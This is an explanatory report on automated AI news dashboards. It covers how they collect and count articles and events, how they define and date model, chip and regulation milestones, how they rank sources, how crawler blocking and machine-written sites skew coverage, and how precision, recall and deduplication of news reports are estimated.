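# Tracking AI progress with automated news and web monitoring: what dashboards measure and how reliable they are

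## What an AI news dashboard is and what it records

An AI news dashboard is a web page that automatically collects articles and other online material about artificial intelligence and turns them into headlines, counts, alerts or scores. A program behind the page checks a list of sources every few minutes or hours. Much of its material comes from feeds, which are machine-readable streams of new items, each from one website or outlet. When a newspaper publishes an article, its feed gains an entry with a title, a date and a link, and the program picks up that entry.

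People build AI news dashboards because nobody can read everything published about AI. *Stop Drowning in AI Information*, from the United Nations University, which makes such a tool, puts the number of AI papers on a single preprint server at 115,471 between January 2025 and February 8, 2026. That figure excludes news, product launches and policy documents. Policy staff, investors and reporters would all like a machine to do the reading. Whether a dashboard shows them how fast AI is progressing depends on what the program counts and on what happens to news before it reaches the program.

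### Four kinds of output

The simplest output is a stream of headlines. For example, World Monitor's *Tech Monitor*, the technology edition of a free dashboard of world events, shows news about AI laboratories, funding, data centres and service outages beside a map. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) is much smaller and lists a few items a day, each with an archived copy of its source. On October 23 and 24, 2026, its items included the launch of a Chinese language model, a prediction by Bill Gates of twenty years of "tumultuous" disruption, and Microsoft's claim that its diagnostic tool outperforms doctors. Because an event, an opinion and a company's claim about itself get the same space on the page, readers have to sort them themselves.

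To count events, the program must do some of that sorting. An event is a single happening, so forty articles about one model launch count as one event. The main AI example is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. It groups news articles into incidents in which AI caused harm or could have. The number of incidents per month is an indicator, a number that a program computes from the collected items.

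World Monitor interrupts the reader with an alert, shown as a breaking-news banner, only when a report is severe, recent and corroborated. Tech Monitor runs on the same engine, so a large outage at an AI provider might trigger one.

The last kind is a single score. The Swiss business school IMD publishes the *AI Safety Clock*, which stands at 18 minutes to midnight, with midnight representing serious harm from AI outside human control. A score is the easiest output to quote and the hardest to check, because turning articles into a number takes far more judgement than listing headlines.

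### From press monitoring to AI dashboards

The method predates the interest in AI. In 2002 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began the Europe Media Monitor to help the Commission follow the press. The centre's brochure *Europe Media Monitor*, from about 2016, describes a chain of small programs. Each article enters as a brief feed item, and the programs add the people and places it mentions, a subject category and a cluster of similar articles. The most active clusters become the top stories. For each cluster about a conflict or disaster, another program records the main event's type, date, place and number of victims. At the time, the system processed around 300,000 articles a day from over 7,000 media websites. By May 2026, according to the centre's *Europe Media Monitor* web page, it covered about 500,000 pages a day from more than 20,000 websites in 80 languages and had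 added large language models to its tools.

Political scientists faced the same problem because they wanted long records of who did what to whom in order to study conflict. *A Guide to Event Data* (Schrodt and Yonamine, 2013) traces the first such projects to the 1970s. The best-known successor is GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone. History of Information dates the paper that presented it, by Kalev Leetaru and Philip Schrodt, to April 2013. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, examined the database in 2019 and found daily files starting in April 2013 and updates every fifteen minutes from February 2015. GDELT's event records go back to 1979, and the GDELT Project's own *Watching Our World Unfold* puts the database's coverage at over 100 languages.

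Monitors specifically for AI appeared in the 2020s. The OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020, and researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana helped prepare its displays of live data, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia welcomes the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory* (2020). A methodology note from the same month lists Event Registry, a news-collection service, as one of three data partners, alongside LinkedIn and an index of academic papers (OECD, 2020). The incidents monitor followed in 2023 and also draws on Event Registry. The AI News Monitor, which Sittar, Guček and Mladenić built to track how the Slovenian and world press cover AI, uses the same service (*Perception of AI in Slovenia*, 2024). In a newer design, a language model does all the reading. UNU's *AI Landscape Monitor* sends queries to AI search engines and compiles their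 summaries into a weekly digest.

Building a dashboard then became much easier. Elie Habib, who runs the music-streaming company Anghami, said he made the first version of World Monitor in a single day in January 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *How Elie Habib Built World Monitor to Track Global Events*). He described what he wanted and an AI coding tool wrote the program. He estimated that writing it by hand would have taken him at least a year, according to *'God's view'*, a report for the news agency AFP (Forster, 2026). War in the Middle East brought the site millions of visits within weeks. Others also built dashboards this way, and Indicator, a publication for investigators who work from public sources, compiled a guide to 38 "situation monitoring" dashboards, many made by people who cannot program. Wei Sun, an analyst interviewed by Forster, thought such pages were more than eye-candy but not "truth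 engines".

### One model, from laboratory to count

On October 24, *The Wire* recorded the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The entry also said that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given the model a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, and that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by November 4. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. A dashboard that counts new leading models per month would have to get many things right to count Kimi K3.1 Pro exactly once.

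While Moonshot is building the model, a news-monitoring program has nothing to detect. A company could train the most capable system in the world and use it only internally without changing any news indicator.

The next step is disclosure, which the company controls. It chooses the date of the announcement, the name and which test results to include. The choice of name can distort the count of events, since two minor updates with new names look like two events, and a large improvement quietly added to an existing product may not look like an event at all. Disclosure probably leaves out a larger share of harmful incidents, because companies have little reason to announce them. OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public and that those in the media and academic publications are likely to be only a small subset.

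Journalists then decide whether to write about the model. A famous company that launches on a quiet day will get more articles than an obscure one that launches during an election, regardless of what the two models can do. Many of the articles will also add no new facts, because outlets reprint agency stories and rewrite press releases.

In the collection step, a program reads only the sources on its list, so if nobody has added Chinese technology sites, a Chinese model may appear late, through English-language coverage. Sources also break. The operators of the Europe Media Monitor have a tool that tests whether the system can still read each source and shows the source's recent output. Without such a check, a broken feed can look like a drop in news. Adding sources inflates the count. Ahmed gave World Monitor's total as more than 450 sources in March 2026, and according to the site it now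 has 1,359 providers. A raw count of its articles would probably have risen over those months even if the amount of news had not changed.

The program must also classify what each article is about. The GDELT Project gives the example of a sentence in which the United States criticises Russia for deploying troops in Crimea, where a clash has injured ten civilians. GDELT records a criticism, a deployment and an attack on civilians as three separate events. A sentence about Kimi K3.1 Pro might likewise yield a launch, a test result and a promise to release open weights. A program that searches for the words "open weights" could record the promise as a release on October 24, when Moonshot had released no weights, and then record a second release when the files appeared. Language models interpret such sentences better than keyword rules do, but they make other errors. Sun warned that a model may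 invent conclusions when it has to judge how significant a report is.

The last step is counting, which is harder than it looks. GDELT keeps one record per event with a count of articles, but the ONS explains that this count covers only the fifteen-minute update in which the event first appeared. A story that starts small and then gets a week of front-page coverage keeps its low initial count. Dates can also be misleading. UNT Libraries note that GDELT's daily files store each record under the day GDELT found the event in the news, which may not be the day it happened. A launch late on October 31 may therefore be counted in November.

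### Attention, events and capability

A dashboard's final number could reflect how much people are writing about AI, how many AI-related events have happened, or what AI systems can do. Readers usually care most about what the systems can do, but news data most directly measure how much people are writing.

A count of articles measures attention directly, because publishing an article is an act of attention. The count requires a stable list of sources, but no theory linking it to attention. The systems' documentation reflects this. OECD's *Event Registry data* calls a cluster of articles on the same news a measure of "news impact", and the GDELT Project's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013) puts quotation marks around "importance" when it introduces indicators based on media attention.

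The number of articles equals the number of events multiplied by the average number of articles per event. Three hundred articles in a month may mean ten model launches with thirty articles each, or five launches with sixty each. If the total doubles the next month, companies may have launched twice as many models, or the press may have published twice as many articles about each launch. A dashboard that merges duplicates can report events and articles separately, as the OECD's incidents monitor does for any search term. Even then, the dashboard counts only events that somebody disclosed and somebody reported. The number of incidents linked to generative AI on the OECD monitor has grown rapidly since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Wider use of generative AI could have caused this growth, but so could journalists starting to look for such stories.

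Event counts also don't measure capability directly, because they treat all events of one type alike. IMD's current assessment mentions four major frontier models released within 25 days, which shows how quickly models are being released, but not how much each improved on the last. GDELT's stability score has a similar problem. It depends only on the type of event, so, as the ONS points out, a protest by ten people gets the same value as a protest by ten thousand.

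Some services try to add the missing measure of an event's size. GDELT Cloud's *Event taxonomy* gives each event a magnitude from 0 to 10, and for technology a 10 stands for "a frontier capability jump". The idea is reasonable, but a program that works from news reports infers the jump from what journalists wrote, without testing the model, and the journalists may have relied on what the company wrote. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro its score of 55 by setting the model tasks and marking the answers. That score has weaknesses too, but it doesn't depend on press interest.

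An article count can give some information about AI capability, but only by inference. The inference assumes that companies disclose a steady share of what they build, that the press covers developments roughly in proportion to their technical importance, and that the dashboard's sources and classifier stay the same. Each assumption can be checked, and each probably fails some of the time.

Media attention is still worth measuring. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share, which rises for some themes, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest. A ministry can use these shares to see which risks the public is hearing about, as long as it doesn't assume that a falling share means a falling risk. The OECD's observatory lists news, search trends, research, investment and software development as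 separate data with separate sources.

### The terms for measuring a dashboard

A few terms from statistics and journalism help describe precisely how well a dashboard works, as distinct from what it measures. In one week, a hypothetical dashboard checks 10,000 articles for reports of new AI models. Careful readers find 200 such reports among the same articles. The base rate, meaning the share of all items examined that are of the kind being tracked, is 2 percent.

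The program flags 300 articles, of which 180 report a new model. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real instances, is 180 out of 300, or 60 percent. Its recall, the share of all real instances that it finds, is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. A user who sees only the flagged list can estimate precision by reading it. Recall is harder to estimate because the 20 missed reports are not on the list.

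A program that rarely errs can still have poor precision when the base rate is low, meaning that few of the articles it reads are relevant. The program wrongly flagged only 120 of the 9,800 irrelevant articles, an error rate of about 1.2 percent, yet those 120 make up two fifths of what the user sees. In a slower week with only 100 real reports, the same program with the same error rates would flag 90 of them and about 121 irrelevant articles, and its precision would drop to roughly 43 percent. Rare events are therefore the hardest to flag without many false alarms, and they are often the ones people most want to hear about.

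Latency is the time between an event and its appearance on the dashboard. If a company announces a model at 9:00 and the headline appears at 9:20, the latency is twenty minutes, measured from the announcement. If the company had already been running the model internally since the summer, the dashboard would be months late in recording the capability.

An independent source establishes a fact for itself instead of repeating another's report or a press release. Suppose fifty newspapers reprint Moonshot's announcement of a model, and Artificial Analysis tests the model. There are then two independent sources, Moonshot and Artificial Analysis, but a program that counts web addresses would count fifty-one.

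## Defining the events to track and choosing the sources

Before a program can count AI events, its operator has to decide what counts as one event. Otherwise, two careful people can read the same announcements and reach different totals. A workable counting rule specifies how important an event must be, what stage it must have reached, which date to give it, when to count two items as one event, and which source to use to settle disputes.

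The importance threshold alone can greatly change a count. The research institute Epoch AI has a database of 3,731 AI models, according to *Records*, its guide to the database's fields. Of these, 1,128 meet at least one test of notability, and 138 were at the frontier when they came out. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the tests, which include having over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, or the best result at the time on a recognised benchmark. Staff may also add a model at their discretion.

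Even Epoch AI defines "frontier" in two ways. Its guide to the fields applies the word to the top five models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, while its *Overview* applies it to the top ten. A news dashboard could rarely use either definition on launch day, because Epoch has a compute figure for only 38 percent of its models.

### Rules for models, chips and regulation

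Many disagreements about counts arise because a single event can have several stages. A company may announce a model in May, let testers use it in June and open it to everyone in August, and a dashboard without a rule for which stage counts as the launch could record three launches. The table below separates the stages for three subjects and names a primary source for each, meaning the source closest to the decision.

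| Subject | Stage | What must have happened | Primary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Announced | The developer has named the model in public | The developer's news page |
| Models | Previewed | Selected outsiders can use it | The developer's page or documentation |
| Models | Released | The public can use it or download its weights | The developer's release notes, or the site that hosts the weights |
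| Chips | Announced | The company has presented the chip or an order for it | The company's press release |
| Chips | Shipped | Customers have received chips | The company's filings with a securities regulator |
| Chips | Licensed for export | A government has approved the sale | The export authority's decision |
| Regulation | Proposed | An official body has published a draft | The legislature's or ministry's page |
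| Regulation | Adopted | The body with the power to do so has passed or signed it | The official journal |
| Regulation | In force | The start date in the text has arrived | The text of the law |
| Regulation | Enforced | An authority has opened a case or imposed a penalty | The authority's published decision |

A full rule for models might count one release when the public can first use or download a new general-purpose model, date that release by the developer's announcement, and treat sizes and modes announced together as one model. Under this rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as one release. When Moonshot publishes the promised weights, the dashboard updates the model's record instead of adding a second release.

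Each stage needs its own date. Epoch's database has a single date field, which may hold the date of publication, announcement or release. If staff know only the month, they enter the 15th, and if they know only the year, they enter July 1. This works for a historical database, but a chart of releases per day would show false peaks on those dates. Company names can also change. By July 2026, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had become SpaceXAI, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used the new name when it reported the launch of Grok 4.5. A program searching for the exact name "xAI" would miss that launch unless someone had added the new name.

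Chips are harder to track because each stage of a deal has its own quantity, and news reports mix these quantities. In an article explaining a move of its AI Safety Clock, IMD (2026) wrote that Nvidia had committed to supply over 260,000 Blackwell chips to South Korea, and that the White House had approved exports of up to 35,000 chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The South Korean figure is a promise to sell, and the Gulf figure is a ceiling on permitted sales. A program that added them would get 295,000 chips without any evidence that a customer had received one. Shipments are difficult to confirm because chip companies' filings usually report revenue, from which outsiders can only estimate the number of chips, and US authorities generally keep individual export licences confidential.

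Trackers of AI regulation can easily confuse a law being "in force" with its being "enforced". The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2, 2025, and most of its penalty provisions from August 2, 2025. IMD nevertheless lists the start of enforcement among the developments of October 2025 to March 2026. The only dated step it gives is Finland becoming the first member state with full enforcement powers in December 2025, which allowed an authority to act but was not itself a fine. A dashboard that logged "EU enforces AI law" each time such a headline appeared could count one statute four times. It can take the start dates from the Act's text in the Official Journal instead of inferring them from headlines.

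The December 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to override state AI laws counts as one adopted order. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but those laws keep their status until a court or legislature changes it.

### Testing a rule on four models in 25 days

IMD's count of four major frontier models in 25 days is a good test case. The four are xAI's Grok 4.1 (November 17, 2025), Google's Gemini 3 (November 18), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 11). The span is 25 days counting both the first and last days.

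The companies' own pages support these dates, but nearly every page contains something that could mislead a program. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announces general availability on November 17 and also describes a "silent rollout" from November 1 to 14, when the company gave preliminary versions to a growing share of users. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* reports that other companies' software could not use the model until November 19, when xAI opened its API, the interface through which programs call a model.

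*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) presented Google's Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview", but everyone with the Gemini app could use it that day. A rule that excludes previews would leave the model out. It is probably better to count a model once people have access to it, since a company can keep the word "preview" on a product for as long as it likes.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the model as "available today", and *Claude Opus 4.5 now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, confirms the date as November 24. But the model's technical name includes the digits 20251101. A program that took the release date from the name would be 23 days early and would put the model outside IMD's period. It can also be unclear what counts as one model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) covers three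 versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro, which the rule above treats as one release.

The dates are therefore correct, but the total of four leaves out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI also released on November 19. According to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), that model briefly took the lead from Gemini. IMD may have wanted to count one flagship per company, which is a reasonable rule, but the article doesn't state it.

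Two open-weight models also fall within the 25 days. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2 on December 1 (DeepSeek, 2025), and the French company Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 3 a day later in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). According to IMD's article, V3.2 matched GPT-5. GPT-5 was about four months old by then, so a rule that counts only leading models could exclude V3.2, while one that counts models close to the lead would include it.

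| Rule | Change to IMD's list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One flagship from each of IMD's four companies, open to the public | None | 4 |
| Exclude models labelled as previews | Remove Gemini 3 Pro | 3 |
| Include specialised leading models | Add GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 |
| Include open-weight flagships | Add DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 | 6 |
| Include all of these and count a major variant separately | Also add DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 8 |

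A program could easily misread an official page about the variant in the last row. DeepSeek called V3.2-Speciale "API-only for now", which might suggest that the company had kept the weights private. But Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a short post by an independent programmer, listed both V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale as open-weight models that day. A program could also pick up the wrong date, because NVIDIA (2025) gives V3.2's release date as December 1 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and December 16 on its own platform. Using the December 16 date would place the model outside the 25 days.

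The 25-day window also makes the pace look faster than it was, because it begins with one release and ends with another. The three gaps between the four releases average eight days, but dividing 25 days by four gives about six. For the rest of the period from October 2025 to March 2026, the article names only two other flagship models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator can avoid this by counting releases per calendar month or quarter and choosing the periods in advance.

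### Official pages, the press and other languages

Checking those dates was quick because the companies had published pages about their models. Official pages are usually the best evidence of what became available and when. They are weaker evidence of quality, since the company is promoting a product, and they tend to omit accidents and abandoned projects. A dashboard needs press coverage to find events that companies would rather not publish, and official pages to check the date and stage of the events the press reports.

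World Monitor's *Data Sources* lists the dashboard's feeds, so anyone can check this balance. The AI category in the technology edition has four: AI News, VentureBeat, The Verge and new research preprints. None is an AI laboratory's own page, so the category would normally pick up a launch only after a journalist had written about it. The general edition also takes some feeds directly from official sources, including the White House, the US Treasury and the securities regulator.

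The program also keeps at most five items per feed and 20 per category. These limits keep the page readable, but the AI category can fill up on a busy day, and counting headlines would then underestimate the amount of that day's news.

Operators also have to choose which languages to cover. World Monitor includes some feeds only when the user has selected their language. Its general edition labels eight feeds as Hungarian and two as Chinese, so a reader using the English version doesn't get them. The two Chinese feeds come from the industry and commerce ministries. The technology edition has no feed marked as Chinese, although Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. An operator who wants to count releases worldwide should start from the countries where developers work and find sources for each. The OECD also has to choose sources when it selects outlets for its incidents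 monitor.

Paywalls limit what a program can read even from a source on its list. A feed often supplies only a headline and a sentence or two. If the headline is "US approves chip exports", the program can't tell whether the article describes a licence, a signed order or a delivery. It could leave the event's stage blank until it finds a primary source.

### Ranking sources by authority

A program needs a way to choose between conflicting sources. World Monitor assigns each news outlet to one of four tiers. World Monitor's *Signal Intelligence* puts the White House, the Pentagon and news agencies such as Reuters and AP in Tier 1. Tier 2 contains major outlets such as the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times, and Tier 3 contains specialists such as MIT Technology Review. Tier 4 contains aggregators and some technology outlets, which the documentation calls useful but in need of corroboration.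 If several outlets report a story, the program displays the one in the highest tier as the main source. The tier also affects the program's confidence in an alert.

World Monitor gives a red "State Media" badge to China's Xinhua and CGTN, Russia's TASS and RT, and Iran's PressTV, and an orange "Caution" badge to Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. It keeps these outlets because they often break domestic news, and because what they report or omit can reveal a government's priorities. This policy makes sense for tracking AI, since a Chinese state outlet may be the first to report a new Chinese rule.

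The orange badge covers "significant state influence or funding", which combines two different criteria. France 24 and Germany's DW are publicly funded and appear in World Monitor's feed list, but neither is on its list of flagged outlets. Their editorial independence may justify leaving them off, but then public funding alone isn't enough for an outlet to be flagged.

Ranking sources by authority costs little to run and takes seconds, and a new website can't reach the top tier just by publishing a lot. But it gives an outlet the same tier for every claim, even though the outlet may be more reliable on some claims than on others. xAI's page is excellent evidence that Grok 4.1 became available on November 17, but much weaker evidence that it was the best model in the world. The White House is the right source for whether it has approved an export, but it has an interest in how well its export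 policy appears to work. In the DeepSeek example, the correct detail about the weights came from an individual's blog, a type of source World Monitor places in Tier 4.

The tiers are also partly arbitrary. World Monitor's documentation puts the BBC in Tier 1 on one page and Tier 2 on another. Two of the four AI feeds in the technology edition, VentureBeat and The Verge, come from Tier 4 outlets, so strictly preferring high tiers would rank much of the edition's AI coverage low. A better system would rank sources separately for each kind of claim, putting the developer first for a release date, an outside tester first for performance, and the official journal first for the text of a law.

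### Sites that block crawlers and machine-written sites

Many news sites, including some good sources, use a file called robots.txt to restrict crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. The file lists crawlers by name, along with the parts of the site each may visit. It works only if crawlers obey it, and Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* notes that typing errors may also make a block ineffective.

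Estimates of how many news sites block AI crawlers depend on which sites are counted, and the largest outlets seem to block more than the rest. Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?*, cited a tracker in which around half of 1,156 news publishers blocked OpenAI. About three quarters of those publishers were American. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* covers 100 of the most visited news sites in the United States and Britain. Search Engine Journal reported that 79 percent of them block at least one crawler that collects training data, and 71 percent block at least one that fetches pages to answer users' questions. The broadest recent figures are from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Its 2026 page *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 49 percent of about 500 publishers block at least one AI crawler.

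How many sites block a dashboard depends on how its program identifies itself. In the IPTC data, 38.1 percent of sites block OpenAI's GPTBot and 32 percent block a crawler from Webhose, which sells news data, but only 3.1 percent block Google's feed reader. A dashboard that reads feeds, as World Monitor does, probably loses few sources. One that relies on AI search engines, as UNU's does, may lose more, including some important outlets. Stan Ventures' *News Publishers Are Increasingly Blocking AI Bots*, a marketing agency's account of the BuzzStream study, lists AP, the BBC and the New York Times among the publishers that blocked every AI crawler tested.

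Blocking also changes the quality of the sources that crawlers can still read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites that a rating organisation had judged poor on facts. Among sites with a readable robots.txt file, 60 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites.

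Their counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. The sample had 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites with such a file, so misinformation sites made up 13 percent of the total. If every site that bars any AI crawler barred a given obedient crawler, that crawler could read 1,271 reputable sites and 448 misinformation sites, and the misinformation share would roughly double to 26 percent. This is a worst case, because most sites that block some crawlers admit others, but blocking clearly raises the misinformation share.

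The mix of countries whose news a crawler can read may also shift. Thunderbit, a company that sells web-scraping software, reported in 2026 that 88 percent of German news sites and 80 percent of French ones blocked at least one AI crawler, while no Russian ones did. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and the national samples may be small. If the pattern is roughly right, a dashboard that depends on AI crawlers will cover Russian news more completely than German news.

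Machine-written news sites have the opposite problem: they are easy to read but contain little useful information. Their operators use language models to rewrite other outlets' stories, usually to earn advertising money, with little or no human editing. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified more than 1,200 of them by May 2025. That figure is a minimum, because such sites seldom disclose how they work and new ones are cheap to set up.

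These articles inflate a count, as reprinted press releases do, and can also spread errors from the original. A dashboard with a fixed list of feeds is fairly safe, because somebody has to add each site. A dashboard that searches the open web is more likely to pick them up, so it needs a list of approved sites, or at least a rule that an unknown site can't be the only evidence for an event.

### When the list of feeds changes

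Suppose a dashboard reads 100 feeds in January and collects 6,000 articles about AI. In February ten feeds stop working, the operator adds 40 new ones, and the total rises to 7,500. The 25 percent increase comes entirely from the new feeds, because the 90 feeds present in both months published 5 percent fewer articles, down from 5,400 to 5,130.

To keep changes in the set of working feeds from distorting growth figures, the operator can calculate growth only from feeds that worked throughout both periods, then link the monthly changes into a longer series. Statisticians use a similar method for price indices when the shops and products they track change. The operator also has to keep a dated record of every feed addition, failure and repair, because nobody can reconstruct the comparison later without one.

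Blocking crawlers can cause the same error more slowly. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. A dashboard that depended on those crawlers would have gradually lost reputable sources, and its article count might have fallen while the press was writing more about AI.

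A dashboard should show a missing feed as missing. In its China data, World Monitor marks a missing source as unavailable instead of entering a zero. It also checks whether the feeds from Xinhua and two Chinese ministries returned dated items, because a top-stories list without a Chinese story might only reflect a quiet day. But its general freshness monitor treats all news feeds as one source among 35, so one feed can fail without changing the displayed status.

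### Estimating what the dashboard misses

Even a stable list of good sources will miss some events. An operator can estimate how many by comparing the dashboard with a second list made under the same counting rule. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. For example, they catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose the dashboard finds 40 model releases in a quarter, a second list contains 30, and 24 releases are on both. The dashboard has found 24 of the 30 on the second list, or 80 percent. If it also finds 80 percent of all releases, its 40 are 80 percent of the total, and the total is 50. The general formula is

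total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The dashboard's estimated recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The two lists together contain 46 different releases, with 24 on both, 16 only on the dashboard and six only on the second list. By this estimate, both lists missed about four releases. The estimate is loose because the numbers are small. A standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from 46, the number already known, to about 55, which puts recall between roughly 73 and 87 percent.

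Matching errors also affect the estimate. If the second list uses a model's technical name and the program fails to match it to the first list, the overlap shrinks. Three failed matches would leave 21 releases in common and raise the estimated total to 57, even though companies had released no more models.

The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make a release more likely to be on the other. Two lists that draw on the same press violate this assumption because both will contain the releases that reporters covered heavily. The overlap is then large and the estimated total is too small. If the overlap in the example were 28, the formula would give only 43 releases, and the dashboard's estimated recall would rise to 93 percent even though it had found nothing new.

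Releases that the press ignores cause a bigger problem, because neither list can contain them. Suppose companies made 80 releases that quarter and journalists covered 50. Two lists compiled from press reports might still produce the original figures of 40, 30 and 24. The formula would correctly estimate the 50 covered releases but leave out the other 30. The dashboard's true recall would be 40 out of 80, or 50 percent.

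An independent list is hard to find. Epoch AI's database is not fully independent, because Epoch finds new models partly by following the news. Epoch aims to add prominent releases within days, but obscure ones may take months. A comparison made soon after a quarter ends would therefore test the dashboard mainly on prominent releases, which are the easiest to detect. The AI model list in GDELT Cloud, a commercial monitoring service, would add no independent check, because GDELT Cloud's *AI models catalog* identifies it as Epoch's list of notable models.

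A better second list would come from records that don't depend on journalists' interest, such as upload dates on Hugging Face or cloud providers' published lists of available models. These records also have gaps, because Hugging Face covers mostly downloadable models and cloud providers choose which models to offer. An operator could therefore estimate coverage separately for open-weight and closed models.

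## Turning articles into counted events

The program has to group articles that report the same event and decide whether each event is a kind the dashboard tracks. Both steps produce errors, and a reader who sees only the final count can't tell how many.

### Recognising the same event in different articles

Exact copies are the easiest duplicates to find. The program strips the formatting from each article and computes a short code, called a hash, from the remaining text. Identical texts always produce identical hashes, so checking a new article against millions of old ones takes a fraction of a second. But changing even one comma produces a different hash, so if a newspaper adds its own opening sentence to an agency story, this method misses the copy.

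A more tolerant method compares the words in two texts. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It ranges from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts with the same words.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives two headlines about the same incident from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. A robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey had punctured a can of bear repellent. The headlines were "1 critical, 54 Amazon workers treated after bear repellent discharge in N.J. Warehouse" and "Amazon bear repellent accident sends 24 workers to the hospital". They contain 13 and 10 words and share four (Amazon, workers, bear, repellent). Together they contain 19 different words, so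 their similarity is 4/19, or 0.21.

Programs often compare sequences of two or more words to preserve some of the word order. The two headlines contain 12 and 9 two-word sequences, and only "bear repellent" appears in both, so their score is 1/20, or 0.05. But if a newspaper reprinted the longer headline with "hurt" in place of "treated", the two versions would share 10 of 14 sequences and score 0.71. Comparing word sequences is therefore a good way to detect lightly edited reprints, but it can't show that two reporters have written separately about the same accident.

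For that, a program needs some representation of meaning. A language model can convert a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The program then compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lists' lengths as vectors makes the result depend only on the angle between them. A value near 1 means the texts are probably about the same subject.

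Russo and colleagues tested these methods on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the database. For each of 475 test reports, a program ranked the existing incidents by similarity. A standard word-matching method put the correct incident in the top three 58 percent of the time, and the best embedding model did so 98 percent of the time. Judging from another of their scores, the embedding model ranked the correct incident first about 95 percent of the time. When it was given only titles, it put the correct incident in the top three just 77 percent of the time, which is a problem for dashboards whose feeds supply little more than a headline.

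A dashboard would probably do worse than this. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program never had to recognise a new one. The researchers also designed the ranking to help human editors, who can choose from a list of three, but an automatic counter has no editor to make that choice. In a second experiment, which added training data in date order, the top-three figure ranged from 88 to 95 percent.

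### Splitting one event and merging two

Whatever the measure of similarity, someone has to choose a threshold above which two articles count as reports of the same event. The program splits one event into several if the threshold is too high and merges different events if it is too low.

Often no threshold avoids both errors. If Moonshot followed Kimi K3.1 Pro with K3.2 Pro, the headlines "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro" and "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.2 Pro" would share four of six different words and score 0.67, over three times as much as the bear-repellent headlines. A program that merged headlines scoring above 0.5 would count the two model releases as one event and would also count the warehouse accident twice. A program that compares embeddings can also merge the two releases, because their headlines mean almost the same thing.

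An operator can add rules that compare details such as version numbers, places and dates. A rule that articles with different version numbers can't report the same release would fix the Moonshot case. But a similar rule about casualty figures would count the warehouse accident as two events, since one headline mentions 54 workers and the other 24. Both figures are right, because 54 workers needed treatment and 24 went to hospital.

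The OECD's incidents monitor sometimes splits one event into several entries and sometimes merges unrelated events into one. Its public page, *AIM*, has two entries dated December 4, 2026, about Bitcoin falling below $50,000 on fears that AI could break its cryptography, one calling it a "market crash" and the other a "sell-off". An entry dated December 5 combines stories about a humanoid robot that Samsung plans to show, draft Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and military robots from the Chinese company Norinco. Merges like this can happen when a program joins every similar pair of articles. If article A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even if A and C have nothing in common. A single round-up article about robots may link several unrelated stories this way.

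Splitting raises the count and merging lowers it, so the two errors could cancel out in a monthly total. They are unlikely to do so consistently, because splitting depends on press attention. A program has many more chances to start a second entry for an event with 200 articles spread over two weeks than for an event with three articles on one day. Counting events instead of articles is supposed to remove the effect of attention, but splitting brings some of it back.

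### How the OECD monitor processes a day's news

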